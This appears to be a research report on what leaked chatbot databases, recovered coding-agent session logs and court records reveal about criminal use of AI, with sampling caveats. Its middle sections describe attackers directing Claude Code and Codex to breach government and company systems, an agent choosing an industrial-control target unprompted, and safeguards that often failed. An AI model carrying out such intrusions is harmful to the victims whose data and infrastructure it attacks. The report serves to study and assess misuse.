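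A handful of examples is too few to estimate a rate of misuse. The suicide questions come from people in danger and test how well a service protects its users, but they aren't misuse in the sense of using AI to harm others. Someone asking how to make methamphetamine may intend to make it or may only be curious. Since the database kept full histories, a researcher could see what each person asked next, which would help distinguish curiosity from a serious attempt.

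Harry's sample may slightly over-represent heavy users. Its 60,000 users averaged nearly 17 messages each, while the whole database, with 300 million messages from at least 25 million users, averages at most 12, though these figures are rounded. If so, the sample would overstate the share of the service's users who made a dangerous request, because heavy users have more chances to make one. The share of messages containing such requests would be less affected.

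Most of the reported findings about 302.ai concern privacy. Images, video and audio took up about 22.3 of the 22.72 terabytes. The 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, but they are the most useful part for studying behaviour because they include prompts, replies, times, costs and the model used. Some contained home addresses and dates of birth that users had probably typed in themselves. Others came from a customer-support chatbot run by a maker of sex dolls. A keyword search for sexual terms would pick up those support chats, even though they record a lawful business answering its customers. Cybernews was investigating a security failure, so the lack of misuse in its published findings is weak evidence that there was none.

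Companion services also store a great deal of lawful private material. Two apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, exposed more than 43 million messages in 2025, according to Fox News. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* (2025) puts the number of users at over 400,000, or about 100 messages each on average. It also reports that some users had spent thousands of dollars on their virtual partners. Claire Boine, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, told WIRED that people who bond with a chatbot are more likely to disclose intimate information.

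Search engines have also exposed chats that users shared. When a user shares a conversation, the service creates a web page for it, and a search engine that finds the page may list it. This happened to ChatGPT and Grok users in 2025 and to Claude users in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports at least 200 Claude conversations in Google's results. Cox (2026), in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data*, lists meeting notes, a therapy app and a dashboard for medical bills among the exposed material. Anyone could view these pages without hacking, which makes them unusually easy to check while they remain online. They are a poor source of evidence about crime because they include only conversations that users chose to share.

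### Why the two kinds of service give opposite pictures

People choose an AI service according to what they want from it, so records from one service may accurately reflect how it is used without reflecting how people use generative AI overall. Taken alone, the data from Muah.ai, GenNomis and Secret Desires could suggest that abuse is one of the main uses of generative AI, while the 302.ai files and the shared Claude chats suggest that people mostly want help with work and their health.

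Suppose that 1,000 people in a million want to make sexual images of someone they know. General services usually refuse such requests, so 900 of these people go to an uncensored site with 3,000 users in all. The other 100 stay among the 997,000 users of a general service. A leak from the uncensored site would show that 30% of its users wanted such images, while a leak from the general service would show about 0.01%. Neither leak alone would show the true share in this invented population, which is 0.1%.

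The same arithmetic complicates comparisons over time. If the general service tightened its safeguards and the last 100 people left for the uncensored site, the general service's records would show less misuse even though nobody's intentions had changed. Some people might instead give up, which would be a real success for the safeguards. Distinguishing these outcomes requires data from both services, before and after the change.

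The divide is also less neat than the published leaks suggest. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents which say that contractors reviewing prompts for Microsoft's Copilot, a general assistant, see large numbers of requests for sexual images. Those reviewers may see a selection weighted towards images or problem cases, so their experience can't show what share of requests are sexual either. But it does indicate that many people try a general service first, or don't know that it will refuse. A database that stores only finished pictures would miss these attempts, since a refused request produces no picture.

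Even a low rate of misuse can involve many people. If one in 10,000 of Chat & Ask AI's 25 million users sought help with a serious crime, that would be 2,500 people. MyLovely.AI had a little over 100,000 users, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*, so it would take a rate of about 2.5% to reach the same number there. Adding such figures across services would require knowing how many people have accounts on more than one. The total would also leave out everyone who runs a model at home, where no company keeps a database. UpGuard could read data from the three role-play chatbots it examined only because their owners had left a debugging page open.

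## Session logs recovered from attackers' machines

When an attacker uses an ordinary chatbot, the AI company holds the record of the conversation, and the attacker copies any useful code to another machine to run it. Someone who later finds that machine can see the code but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. A coding agent's session logs contain the request, the code and the result, all stored on the machine where the agent runs. In 2026, several groups of security researchers published findings from such logs, after attackers had left their machines open or worked from servers that belonged to someone else.

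### What the agents leave behind

Most of the popular AI coding tools keep a local history. IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, a guide to one forensic program, lists where Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and Continue store their files. Binalyze's *AI Sessions* describes a similar program that summarizes each session by listing when the agent ran, which project it worked on, and how many prompts and tool calls it included. An investigator with a thousand sessions can use these summaries to decide which to read first. Attackers may switch tools partway through a job, so Wolfert (2026) demonstrates, on invented data, a program that merges Cursor and Claude Code histories into a single timeline.

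Recovered machines can hold permission files as well as transcripts. Claude Code users can tell it to stop asking permission for a particular command, and it then saves the approved command in a permission file, along with any password the command contains. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 passwords and keys that developers had exposed this way across 1,994 public code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Cisco Talos recovered one attacker's permission file, which had 121 approved command patterns. No conversations survived in that case, but the analysts could still work out what the agent was supposed to do from the permission file and the standing instructions the attacker had written for the agent.

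Anyone who controls a machine can change the session logs stored on it. *Lab Notes* (2026), a blog post on Claude Code's logs as forensic evidence, warns that an intruder on a developer's computer can delete or modify them, and recommends that companies send copies of agent logs to a protected location. Attackers have no reason to send copies of their own agents' logs elsewhere, so researchers who recover those logs need to check them against other evidence, such as scripts, output files or the victims' records.

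### Four collections

Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found publicly accessible evidence of several attacks while testing new ways to watch hackers' activity online. Claims Journal (2026) reported on 25 February that one set of files included long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Gambit announced $61 million in funding the same day, so it had a commercial interest in publicity. It published its full technical report on 10 April, after a delay to give the affected organisations time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

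The second collection came from the open server mentioned earlier, which held records of more than 900 break-ins. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes over 13,000 files in more than 150 folders, left by an operation that scanned millions of internet addresses for a known flaw in web software and collected passwords and keys from the systems it broke into. According to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, Zach Stanford, a security researcher at Microsoft, and Renzon Cruz of Palo Alto Networks wrote the report, and the server had been active since at least September 2025.

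OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is the original study of the 14-company case. The researchers got the intruder's folder from a friend who owned the hacked server. It held so many sessions that they had Claude write a program to help sort them.

Cisco Talos published its study in August 2026, using files from many attackers.

| Study | Stated size | Main finding | Main limit |
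|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit Security | 1,088 prompts, 5,317 commands, 34 sessions | Breach of nine Mexican government bodies, with Claude Code behind about 75% of remote commands | Some of the named victims deny a breach |
| The DFIR Report | Over 13,000 files | Over 900 confirmed exploits | No measure of how much AI contributed |
| OALABS Research | Over 1,000 sessions | At least 14 companies breached | One attacker, and no evidence of profit |
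| Cisco Talos | "A significant corpus" | Very uneven skill and results | No size or selection rule |

Talos does not say how many files it collected, how many people were behind them, or how it chose which files to collect. It describes about eleven cases in detail, chosen to cover the breadth of what it found. That is a sensible way to illustrate variety but a poor basis for percentages. When Talos writes that "a lot of actors" used AI to look for software vulnerabilities, a reader can't tell whether that means a tenth of the collection or most of it.

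Even the studies that give numbers are hard to compare, because sessions vary so much in length. Claude Code ran an average of 156 commands per session in the 34 Mexican sessions. One operator in the Talos collection had 64 sessions with just over 500 shell actions (commands run on the computer), or about eight per session. Another had only two sessions but more than 4,200 tool actions, most of them shell commands, or over 2,100 per session.

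The OALABS total of 1,000 sessions may also overstate the attacker's use, because the stolen copy of Claude Code still held the software developer's own sessions, which covered website design and other harmless work. The researchers put the sessions in date order and found that the attacker had controlled the developer's server from 2 February 2026 and had copied the whole installation to another machine on 16 February. OALABS describes the 1,000 sessions once as everything it collected and once as the attacker's sessions, so it is unclear whether the total includes the developer's work.

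### Who did the work

Gambit comes closest to measuring the agent's share of the work. The attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. Gambit calculated that Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the commands executed remotely during the intrusion. If the 5,317 commands are that 75%, the attacker or conventional tools ran about 1,800 more. But the percentage gives every command equal weight, whether it lists a folder's contents or copies a taxpayer database, and it leaves out the decision to attack the tax authority.

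Much of the attacker's own work came before the first break-in. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) reports that the attacker had set up the project, written prompts and approved command patterns by November 2025, weeks before the first attack in late December. During the attack, the same person asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems and for ideas about where else the government might store identity records. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, took the requests for ideas as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic.

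Claude also picked out a target without being told to. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the files on the Monterrey water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker had told Claude to survey the utility's office network. Claude identified a server that linked the office to the industrial control systems, assessed its importance and classed it as a promising target. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had previously been interested in such systems or knew much about them. Counting commands would not capture this contribution either, although it changed the direction of the attack.

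A program automatically sent OpenAI's models data from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers, and the models returned 2,597 reports on what the servers contained. VPNCentral writes that the attacker built this program, which was 17,550 lines long. Dragos describes a 17,000-line program used in the same operation and says Claude wrote all of it. These are probably the same program, in which case the attacker did little more than ask Claude to write it.

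The person in the OALABS case seems to have contributed less. Help Net Security reports that he often gave vague instructions, some only two words long, and left Claude to research the target, find a weakness, write the code and collect the data. Claude then wrote a report on each successful break-in, with an estimate of what the stolen data was worth.

The Bissa operator used AI mainly to maintain software. The transcripts show Claude Code reading the scanner's code, investigating why it had missed some targets, reviewing its test results and writing documentation. The operator also ran OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, on the same machine. The scanner did the repetitive work of checking addresses and recording hits, as such programs did long before language models, so the 900 exploits should not be counted as break-ins by an AI agent. Claude's fixes may have led to many of them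 or very few, and The DFIR Report does not estimate how many.

None of the four studies measured uplift. Dragos judges that AI reduced days or weeks of programming to hours. The "days or weeks" is an expert's estimate of how long such work usually takes. The dated versions of the programs support the "hours", since one went from a basic tool to a polished one within two days. Claims about how many people AI replaced are weaker. Gambit's April report presents the Mexican operation as one person doing the work of a team, but in March the company had told the news site Dark Reading that a small group was responsible, probably fewer than five people, which would make the operation much less surprising.

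### Novices and experts

Talos concludes that what people achieve with AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Its analysts judged skill partly from the questions people asked. One person who wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic could describe what it should do but showed little understanding of how it worked. The agent produced a basic version, and the rest of the log is mostly requests for fixes and arguments with the model. The person seemed to already control nearly 2,000 hacked Android TVs, so even a crude tool could have done damage.

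Hephaestus is a toolkit that splits each intrusion among more than a dozen specialised agents. It could go from studying a victim to establishing lasting access without any human action. Talos found that its operators had used it over several months and broken into a series of organisations, mostly in South-East Asia.

Many operators were skilled at one part of the work and poor at another. Talos rates the operator of a bulk-mail platform as intermediate to advanced at sending mail and novice to intermediate at programming. He understood how e-mail companies judge senders and came up with several of the platform's main ideas, but he left nearly all the programming to the agent, sometimes with no more instruction than "u do it". A French speaker who collected stolen passwords was better at running attacks than at writing the software for them. AI made up for a specific weakness in people like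 these, and a single label such as "low-skilled" would not show which skills they had and which they lacked.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) states that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because hackers of very different kinds had each kept up campaigns against many victims that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. This and Talos's finding could easily both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. Talos compares people who all use AI and finds that the experts among them do better, while Anthropic compares today's attackers with those of the previous year and finds that less skilled people can now do more. If both are true, investigators would have trouble identifying an attacker from the quality of the work, even though skill still affected the results.

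The OALABS attacker is harder to reconcile with Talos's account, in which novices end up with tools that have limited functions and that they can't improve. He got into at least 14 companies. His mistakes are better evidence that he was a novice than his short prompts, since an expert who trusted the agent might also write short prompts. He gave Claude his résumé, and he confirmed his home internet address while looking into a possible break-in on one of his own machines. Perhaps the agent could help a novice steal data but not sell it, which would fit both studies, though one attacker is too few to tell.

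### What went wrong

Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and they mostly notice the successful ones. Session logs also include failed attacks, and the four collections contain many of them.

The bulk-mail platform malfunctioned in some way throughout its recorded history. Day after day, every message failed a check that mail companies use to confirm a sender's identity, until Gmail began limiting the platform's mail. One report showed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, which the operator found hard to believe. The agent spent much of its time repairing faults that its earlier changes had caused, and the operator once asked it for a chronology of who had changed what.

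Other failures came from the targets' defences or from weak attack code. In the log of a Brazilian Portuguese speaker, the agent tried around 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. A Chinese speaker's agent repeatedly tried to take over a video server, then recorded that it had failed. The French speaker's software had features that did not work as advertised. Its target list named 9,180 computers, and its output folder contained material from 54 of them, about 0.6%. Some of the passwords stolen from these victims could have opened other systems.

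In Mexico, Claude's attempts to log in to the water utility's industrial server failed, and Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had reached the control systems. SOCRadar attributes the utility's resistance to better maintenance and password practices. But the attacker had already got deep into the utility's office network and took thousands of procurement and bidding records.

Prompts and file names can make attackers' AI capabilities look greater than the evidence supports. A Turkish speaker wanted several AI agents to work in parallel on different servers and take orders by Telegram. Talos found prompts discussing this idea but no evidence that the system ever worked. The Bissa scanner had a module for a flaw in a WordPress plug-in, but the part that The DFIR Report recovered could only check which version a website was running.

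The models' safeguards blocked some requests but often failed. Only OALABS reports a count, with ten policy blocks (nine from Claude and one from Codex) in more than 1,000 sessions. This rate of about 1% is hard to interpret because the session total may include the developer's harmless sessions, and a count of formal blocks may miss refusals that a model worded as ordinary replies. The researchers also ran into several blocks while using Claude to build their log-sorting program, so a block in a log is weak evidence that the user was a criminal.

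### Legitimate work in the same files

Some of the people in the Talos collection were probably legitimate security researchers rather than attackers. Companies pay outsiders to report security flaws through schemes called bug bounties, and these researchers use the same agents as attackers and leave the same files. One had organised a workspace around a real private scheme on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others. The instructions listed the systems the researcher could and could not test, the kinds of test that were banned, and the rewards, which ranged from $100 to $1,600. The agent had helped produce more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report. Talos judged this to be a legitimate researcher and found several similar cases.

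These files affect any statistic drawn from recovered logs, because a search for attack commands would pick up the Bugcrowd researcher, perhaps more often than a criminal who used the agent less. The best evidence of legitimacy was the written limits and whether the work stayed within them, rather than the commands. Even written limits can mislead, because anyone can write a list of permitted targets. The Chinese speaker repeatedly described the work as a hacking competition, but the targets seemed to be live services, including surveillance cameras. The agent found that recordings, some nearly a day long, were available without an account.

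Some people fell between these cases, and Talos could not place them. One kept asking for critical flaws of every kind, gave the agent no direction and grew frustrated with the results. Talos concluded that this person was probably hoping to earn bounties with reports they didn't understand. The agent sometimes put such reports straight into the person's drafts folder. The likely harm is to the bounty schemes, whose staff have to read large numbers of poor reports. Few people would call that cybercrime, though the log also contains a request to plant a backdoor, a hidden way back into the target's system.

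### Evidence of harm

The Mexican case has the largest claimed losses. Gambit first reported about 150 gigabytes of stolen data and named eight public bodies, including the tax authority and the Monterrey water utility. The April report added a ninth, Mexico City's health department. The total of 195 million taxpayer records exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it presumably includes companies, duplicates and people who have died. About 220 million more records came from Mexico City's civil registry.

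Records that an attacker could access should also be counted separately from records the attacker stole. At the electoral institute, the attacker took about 13,800 voter-card records, while Gambit estimated that tens of millions were accessible. For the state of Tamaulipas, SOCRadar lists a compromise of the system that manages staff accounts but gives no number of stolen records.

Several of the alleged victims dispute the story. The electoral institute said in February that it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. A government body may deny a breach because it didn't happen, because its staff haven't found it or because admitting it would be embarrassing. The Mexican authorities said in December that they were investigating breaches at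 various public institutions, but it is unclear whether these were the same breaches.

Other evidence supports at least part of Gambit's account. Anthropic investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts involved, so the conversations were real. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them scripts written by AI, and concluded that the water utility had suffered a significant compromise. But Gambit supplied the material, so Dragos's analysis is a second opinion on the same evidence. OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but said that its models had refused to help, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports that Gambit attributes to them. The two companies may be describing different requests, and OpenAI could settle the question from its own records.

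The DFIR Report checked more directly, by notifying companies whose data was on the Bissa server and working with some of their security teams. The number of victims is still uncertain. The study refers to more than 900 successful exploits in one place and more than 900 companies in another, but a company with several vulnerable servers could appear more than once. Stolen files are even easier to overcount. The operator's online archive contained more than 65,000 entries but only a little over 30,000 distinct file names, because the software had packed and uploaded the same files repeatedly.

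The server also held data that the researchers could not trace to the scanner. They describe three victims in detail. For a tax advisory firm, they found direct evidence of an exploit. For a digital-asset company and a payroll company, they found stolen business records but no trace of how the operator got in. The operator might have used a password stolen elsewhere or bought the access. The Claude transcripts in another folder are not evidence that Claude had any part in those two thefts.

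Evidence that anyone made money is even scarcer. OALABS found reports estimating how much the stolen data could sell for, including one titled "Goldmine", and advice on how to sell it, but nothing in the logs confirmed that the attacker had sold anything or stolen any funds. He may have failed, or he may have sold the data somewhere that left no record in the folder. In the Talos collection, a Spanish speaker's agent copied a database with over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal, but Talos does not report that the withdrawal went through.

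Later cases involve larger thefts but don't necessarily fill this gap. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) counts the records stolen from four organisations, but that count doesn't show what the thief earned from them. In the July 2026 operation, CloudSEK found its strongest evidence of cryptocurrency theft between 16 and 20 July, and evidence that the attacker then merged the stolen wallet keys into larger collections. Researchers have since obtained another set of agent logs from a server belonging to the Aur0ra ransomware group.

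The clearest proof of income in the four studies is the record of mining-pool payments to the Turkish speaker, whose scheme had 582 hacked machines connected at its peak. This person used AI constantly, but in the recovered conversations the agent repaired logins, scheduled tasks and maintained servers. It may also have helped build the mining software in sessions that no longer exist.

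## Seized devices, warrants and court records

A folder recovered from an attacker's server may show in detail what someone did with an AI agent, but it seldom shows who they were or what happened to them afterwards. Police can often establish both. They can search a home, interview witnesses and compel a company to hand over an account's records. If the case goes to trial, the defence has a strong incentive to look for errors in that evidence. But few AI records reach court, and lawyers choose to present the evidence that helps their case.

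### From a phone to a courtroom

Several of the examples below come from the prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver accused of starting the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025. In the United States, AI records usually reach a court as follows:

1. Examination of a device. Officers seize a phone or computer under a warrant, and specialists copy what is on it, which may include prompts, replies and generated pictures. In Rinderknecht's case a federal agent helped to retrieve data from two phones, according to News Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect’s vision of burning city* (2026).
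2. A preservation request. An agency can ask an AI company to keep a copy of an account's data, typically for 90 days, while it seeks a court order. The company does not have to disclose anything at this stage, as Anthropic explains. Delay can be costly. By the time investigators looked into the fire, the phone company Verizon no longer had its location data for that night.
3. A warrant to the provider. An agent sets out the grounds in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether they are sufficient. A subpoena, which is easier to get, can be enough for names and payment details.
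4. The provider's return. The company sends the data it holds on the account, which can include files as well as prompts and replies.
5. Quotation. Investigators pick passages for the affidavit that supports an arrest. Prosecutors later pick exhibits for the trial, and the judge may exclude some of them.

US law does not mention chatbots, so the warrant requirement in the third step depends on interpretation. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and replies are "contents of electronic communications" under the Stored Communications Act, as search queries are, and that police therefore need a warrant. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, but allows the company to disclose data without one if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious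 injury. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that lists a subpoena, court order or warrant.

The public can eventually read the affidavit, if the court has unsealed it, and news coverage of the trial. Sometimes it learns little more than that a warrant existed. The FBI served a warrant on xAI and obtained a suspect's Grok prompts, but the warrant was still under seal when Pfefferkorn wrote about it.

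### The first known warrant for a ChatGPT user

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed a federal search warrant asking OpenAI for a user's data. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, identified it as the first known warrant of its kind. Homeland Security Investigations had been trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried CSAM. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and shared some of his prompts and the replies. The agency then asked OpenAI which account they came from.

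In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers the warrant very unlikely to have picked out the wrong person, because it specified long replies that only one account would have received. The government also asked for the user's other conversations, name, address and payment data. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, and nobody has made its contents public.

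Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) names the case as *United States v. Hoehner*. The case provides very little evidence about AI misuse. Gizmodo notes that the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes. In one, the user asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The investigators apparently identified their suspect from personal details he had given the undercover agent, so OpenAI's records may not have helped much even in finding him.

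A "reverse prompt warrant" could produce something closer to a research sample. It would list every account that had used particular words in a prompt, including those of novelists, students and curious people. Police have made Google list everyone who searched for a particular phrase, and Pfefferkorn expects them to try the same with prompts. However, OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously", which such a warrant could not do.

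### Three prompts out of 8,000

The arrest affidavit in the Palisades fire case quotes three of Rinderknecht's prompts to ChatGPT (published with U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Criminal Complaint by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, 2025). Luciano-Adams (2026) reported from the trial, in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind*, that investigators had more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT. If each prompt counts as one interaction, the affidavit quotes less than 0.04% of them. The agent who wrote the affidavit stated that he meant it only to show probable cause and left out much of what he knew.

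Other records corroborate one of the three prompts unusually well, leaving little doubt about who typed it, when or where. Cameras first picked up the fire at about 12:12 a.m. on 1 January, and Rinderknecht got through to emergency services at about 12:17. During that call he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes. He was recording his phone's screen at the time, and phone-company data placed him near the bottom of the trail.

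The prompt alone doesn't show what he meant by it. He might have been afraid that he had started the fire by accident, but the agent thought he was creating evidence for an innocent explanation. The agent's interpretation depends on evidence about the fire itself, since investigators had ruled out a cigarette because of the weather and how fast the flames grew.

In another prompt, from November 2024, Rinderknecht said he had burned his Bible and found it liberating. He had told a relative the same thing in a message in August. The earlier message makes the prompt less likely to be a joke or an invention, though both are his own claims. His lawyer, Steve Haney, argued in court that burning one's own Bible was religious protest and not arson, according to the Miami Herald.

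The remaining prompt, from July 2024, asked for a painting of a burning forest, a fleeing crowd and rich people laughing behind a wall. Prosecutors have quoted two versions of what seems to be this request. The version in the affidavit is polished and begins "A dystopian painting divided into distinct parts". The version jurors saw, according to Newsday (2026), began "So on the far left, we're going to have a burning forest". These may be separate requests, but ChatGPT at that time normally rewrote image requests in more detail before passing them to the image generator, so the affidavit may have quoted the model's wording as the defendant's.

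Judge Anne Hwang barred the generated images from the first trial, according to AP's *Judge bars certain evidence from the trial of the man accused* (2026). Haney had called them "very, very prejudicial" and said prosecutors had taken them out of context. Jurors still heard about the prompts. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that they also learned that ChatGPT had objected to some scenes as too violent and that Rinderknecht had sworn at it. Hwang told the jurors to treat the ChatGPT records as possible evidence of motive, intent or state of mind, but not as evidence that he had set the fire.

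The lead investigator testified that Rinderknecht used ChatGPT as a "diary", complaining about inequality, climate change and loneliness. The investigator also described prompts from the summer of 2025 in which Rinderknecht asked for the address of DoorDash's chief executive and said he was going to kill him. Those prompts came months after the fire, so they are poor evidence of what he intended on the night it began, and the charges concerned only the fires.

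The first jury in Jonathan Rinderknecht's Palisades Fire case could not agree, and ten of its twelve members favoured acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026). The Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026) quotes lawyers and academics who doubted that the AI evidence had impressed jurors as much as prosecutors hoped. Prosecutors dropped one of the three original charges before the retrial, according to Abel's *Rinderknecht retrial about to begin in Los Angeles* (2026). A second jury convicted him in November, according to CBS News' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case* (2026). Eastman's *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (2026) reports that jurors cited his own testimony as key evidence. Neither the hung jury nor the conviction should be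 attributed to the ChatGPT records.

The verdict legally establishes who started the Palisades fire, but it doesn't make this a case of AI misuse, because nothing made public shows that ChatGPT helped the defendant start it. The fire should be counted among crimes in which police found ChatGPT records, but not among crimes committed with ChatGPT's help.

### Prompts as part of the offence

In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest of Steven Anderegg, a 42-year-old from Wisconsin accused of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children (*United States v. Anderegg*). heise online's *Arrest in the USA* puts the total at about 13,000 images. Investigators found the pictures and explicit text prompts on his devices. He also allegedly described his method to a 15-year-old boy and sent him some of the images on Instagram.

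These records include evidence that a typical database leak lacks. The prompts and images show what the user asked for and what he got. If the allegations are true, the Instagram messages show that he also sent some of the images to a child. The prompts may have existed only on the seized devices, because people can run Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

A well-documented act may still not be a crime. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, ruling that the US Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home when it depicts no real child. The charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending obscene material to a minor remained, and the government appealed the dismissal.

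The Las Vegas case is harder to assess. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel just before it exploded. Six days later police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. They found he had asked it about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune (2025). The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that he asked about explosives the day before he rented the truck.

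Las Vegas police released some of the suspect's ChatGPT logs, according to The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025). This was more than the public sees so early in most cases. But police were still examining his laptop, phone and watch, and because he was dead, there would be no trial at which a defence lawyer could ask what else he had read or whom else he had consulted.

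Livelsberger was very likely planning the explosion when he asked the questions, given their timing and subject. It is much less clear whether the answers helped him. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already available online and warned him against harmful activity. As a Green Beret who had served twice in Afghanistan, he could probably have managed without a chatbot, but he may still have saved time, or gained confidence from having his plan discussed as an ordinary practical problem. Experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was cause for concern.

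A trial might not have resolved this. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant committed the offence, but rarely that he couldn't have done it without AI, so they have little reason to collect evidence on uplift. Defence lawyers have little reason to raise the question either, since arguing that a client could have built a bomb unaided is unlikely to help him.

### Seizing a whole service

When police take over a service, they may get the records of all its users at once. Operation Cumberland, led by Denmark and supported by the EU police agency Europol, began with a Danish man who ran an online platform where he distributed AI-generated CSAM he had made. Police arrested him in November 2024. Users had paid a small amount online for a password.

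Europol announced the wider results on 28 February 2025. Police forces from 19 countries had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25, searched 33 homes and seized 173 electronic devices. Europol said the investigation was especially difficult because many countries lacked laws on AI-generated material.

Europol described one of the 273 suspects as making the material and the others as paying to see it, which they could do without using an image generator themselves. The number of suspects is therefore some evidence of demand for such images, but almost none of how many people make them. The 173 devices might show whether some customers also generated their own, but Europol's announcement gave no findings from them.

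In December 2024 Microsoft brought a civil case against a network it calls Storm-2139, suing ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Members of the network had collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers accidentally exposed online, used them to reach AI services including Microsoft's own, and resold the access with instructions for making forbidden content such as sexual images of celebrities. The suit allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on.

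The seizure led to a second source of evidence, the members' own messages. After the case became public in January, members speculated in the network's chat channels about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others e-mailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations.

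Microsoft divided the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the images. A count of misuse cases would depend on which group was counted. An e-mail from a member who wants to shift the blame is weak evidence without corroboration. Microsoft announced no arrests, and it was the victim, the investigator and the owner of many of the logs.

Stolen access also distorts any count of abusers by account, because a hacked company would be counted as the abuser and ten users sharing one stolen login would be counted as one.

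### Other court cases of 2026

In 2026, several courts dealt with AI logs in cases where the AI had no part in the alleged crime, or where someone other than the police wanted the records. Bradley Heppner, the former chair of the financial company GWG Holdings, had used Claude to work on his defence against fraud charges. In February, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the conversations. One of his reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GWG Holdings Chair’s Conversations With AI Bot Lack Privilege* (2026), was that "Claude is not an attorney". The ruling, which Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026) describes as covering a consumer AI tool, allows prosecutors to read a defendant's chats about the case against him. Those chats come after the alleged crime, so they would distort any study that assumed a defendant's log recorded the planning of the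 crime.

In April a judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalking victim's lawyers her former boyfriend's chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A private person obtained through a civil suit the kind of record that police need a warrant for.

The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University concern OpenAI's conduct as well as the gunman's. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Florida opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 and later sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Both sides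 in these cases have an interest in what the chats show about ChatGPT's influence, which was barely an issue in the Palisades prosecution, though each side will still quote the passages that support its case.

### How often governments ask

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it receives. The figures below come from the late 2024 and late 2025 editions of its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and from its *Trust & transparency* page.

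| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

Non-content requests cover information such as a user's name, while content requests cover prompts, replies and files. Total requests and content requests each rose about elevenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

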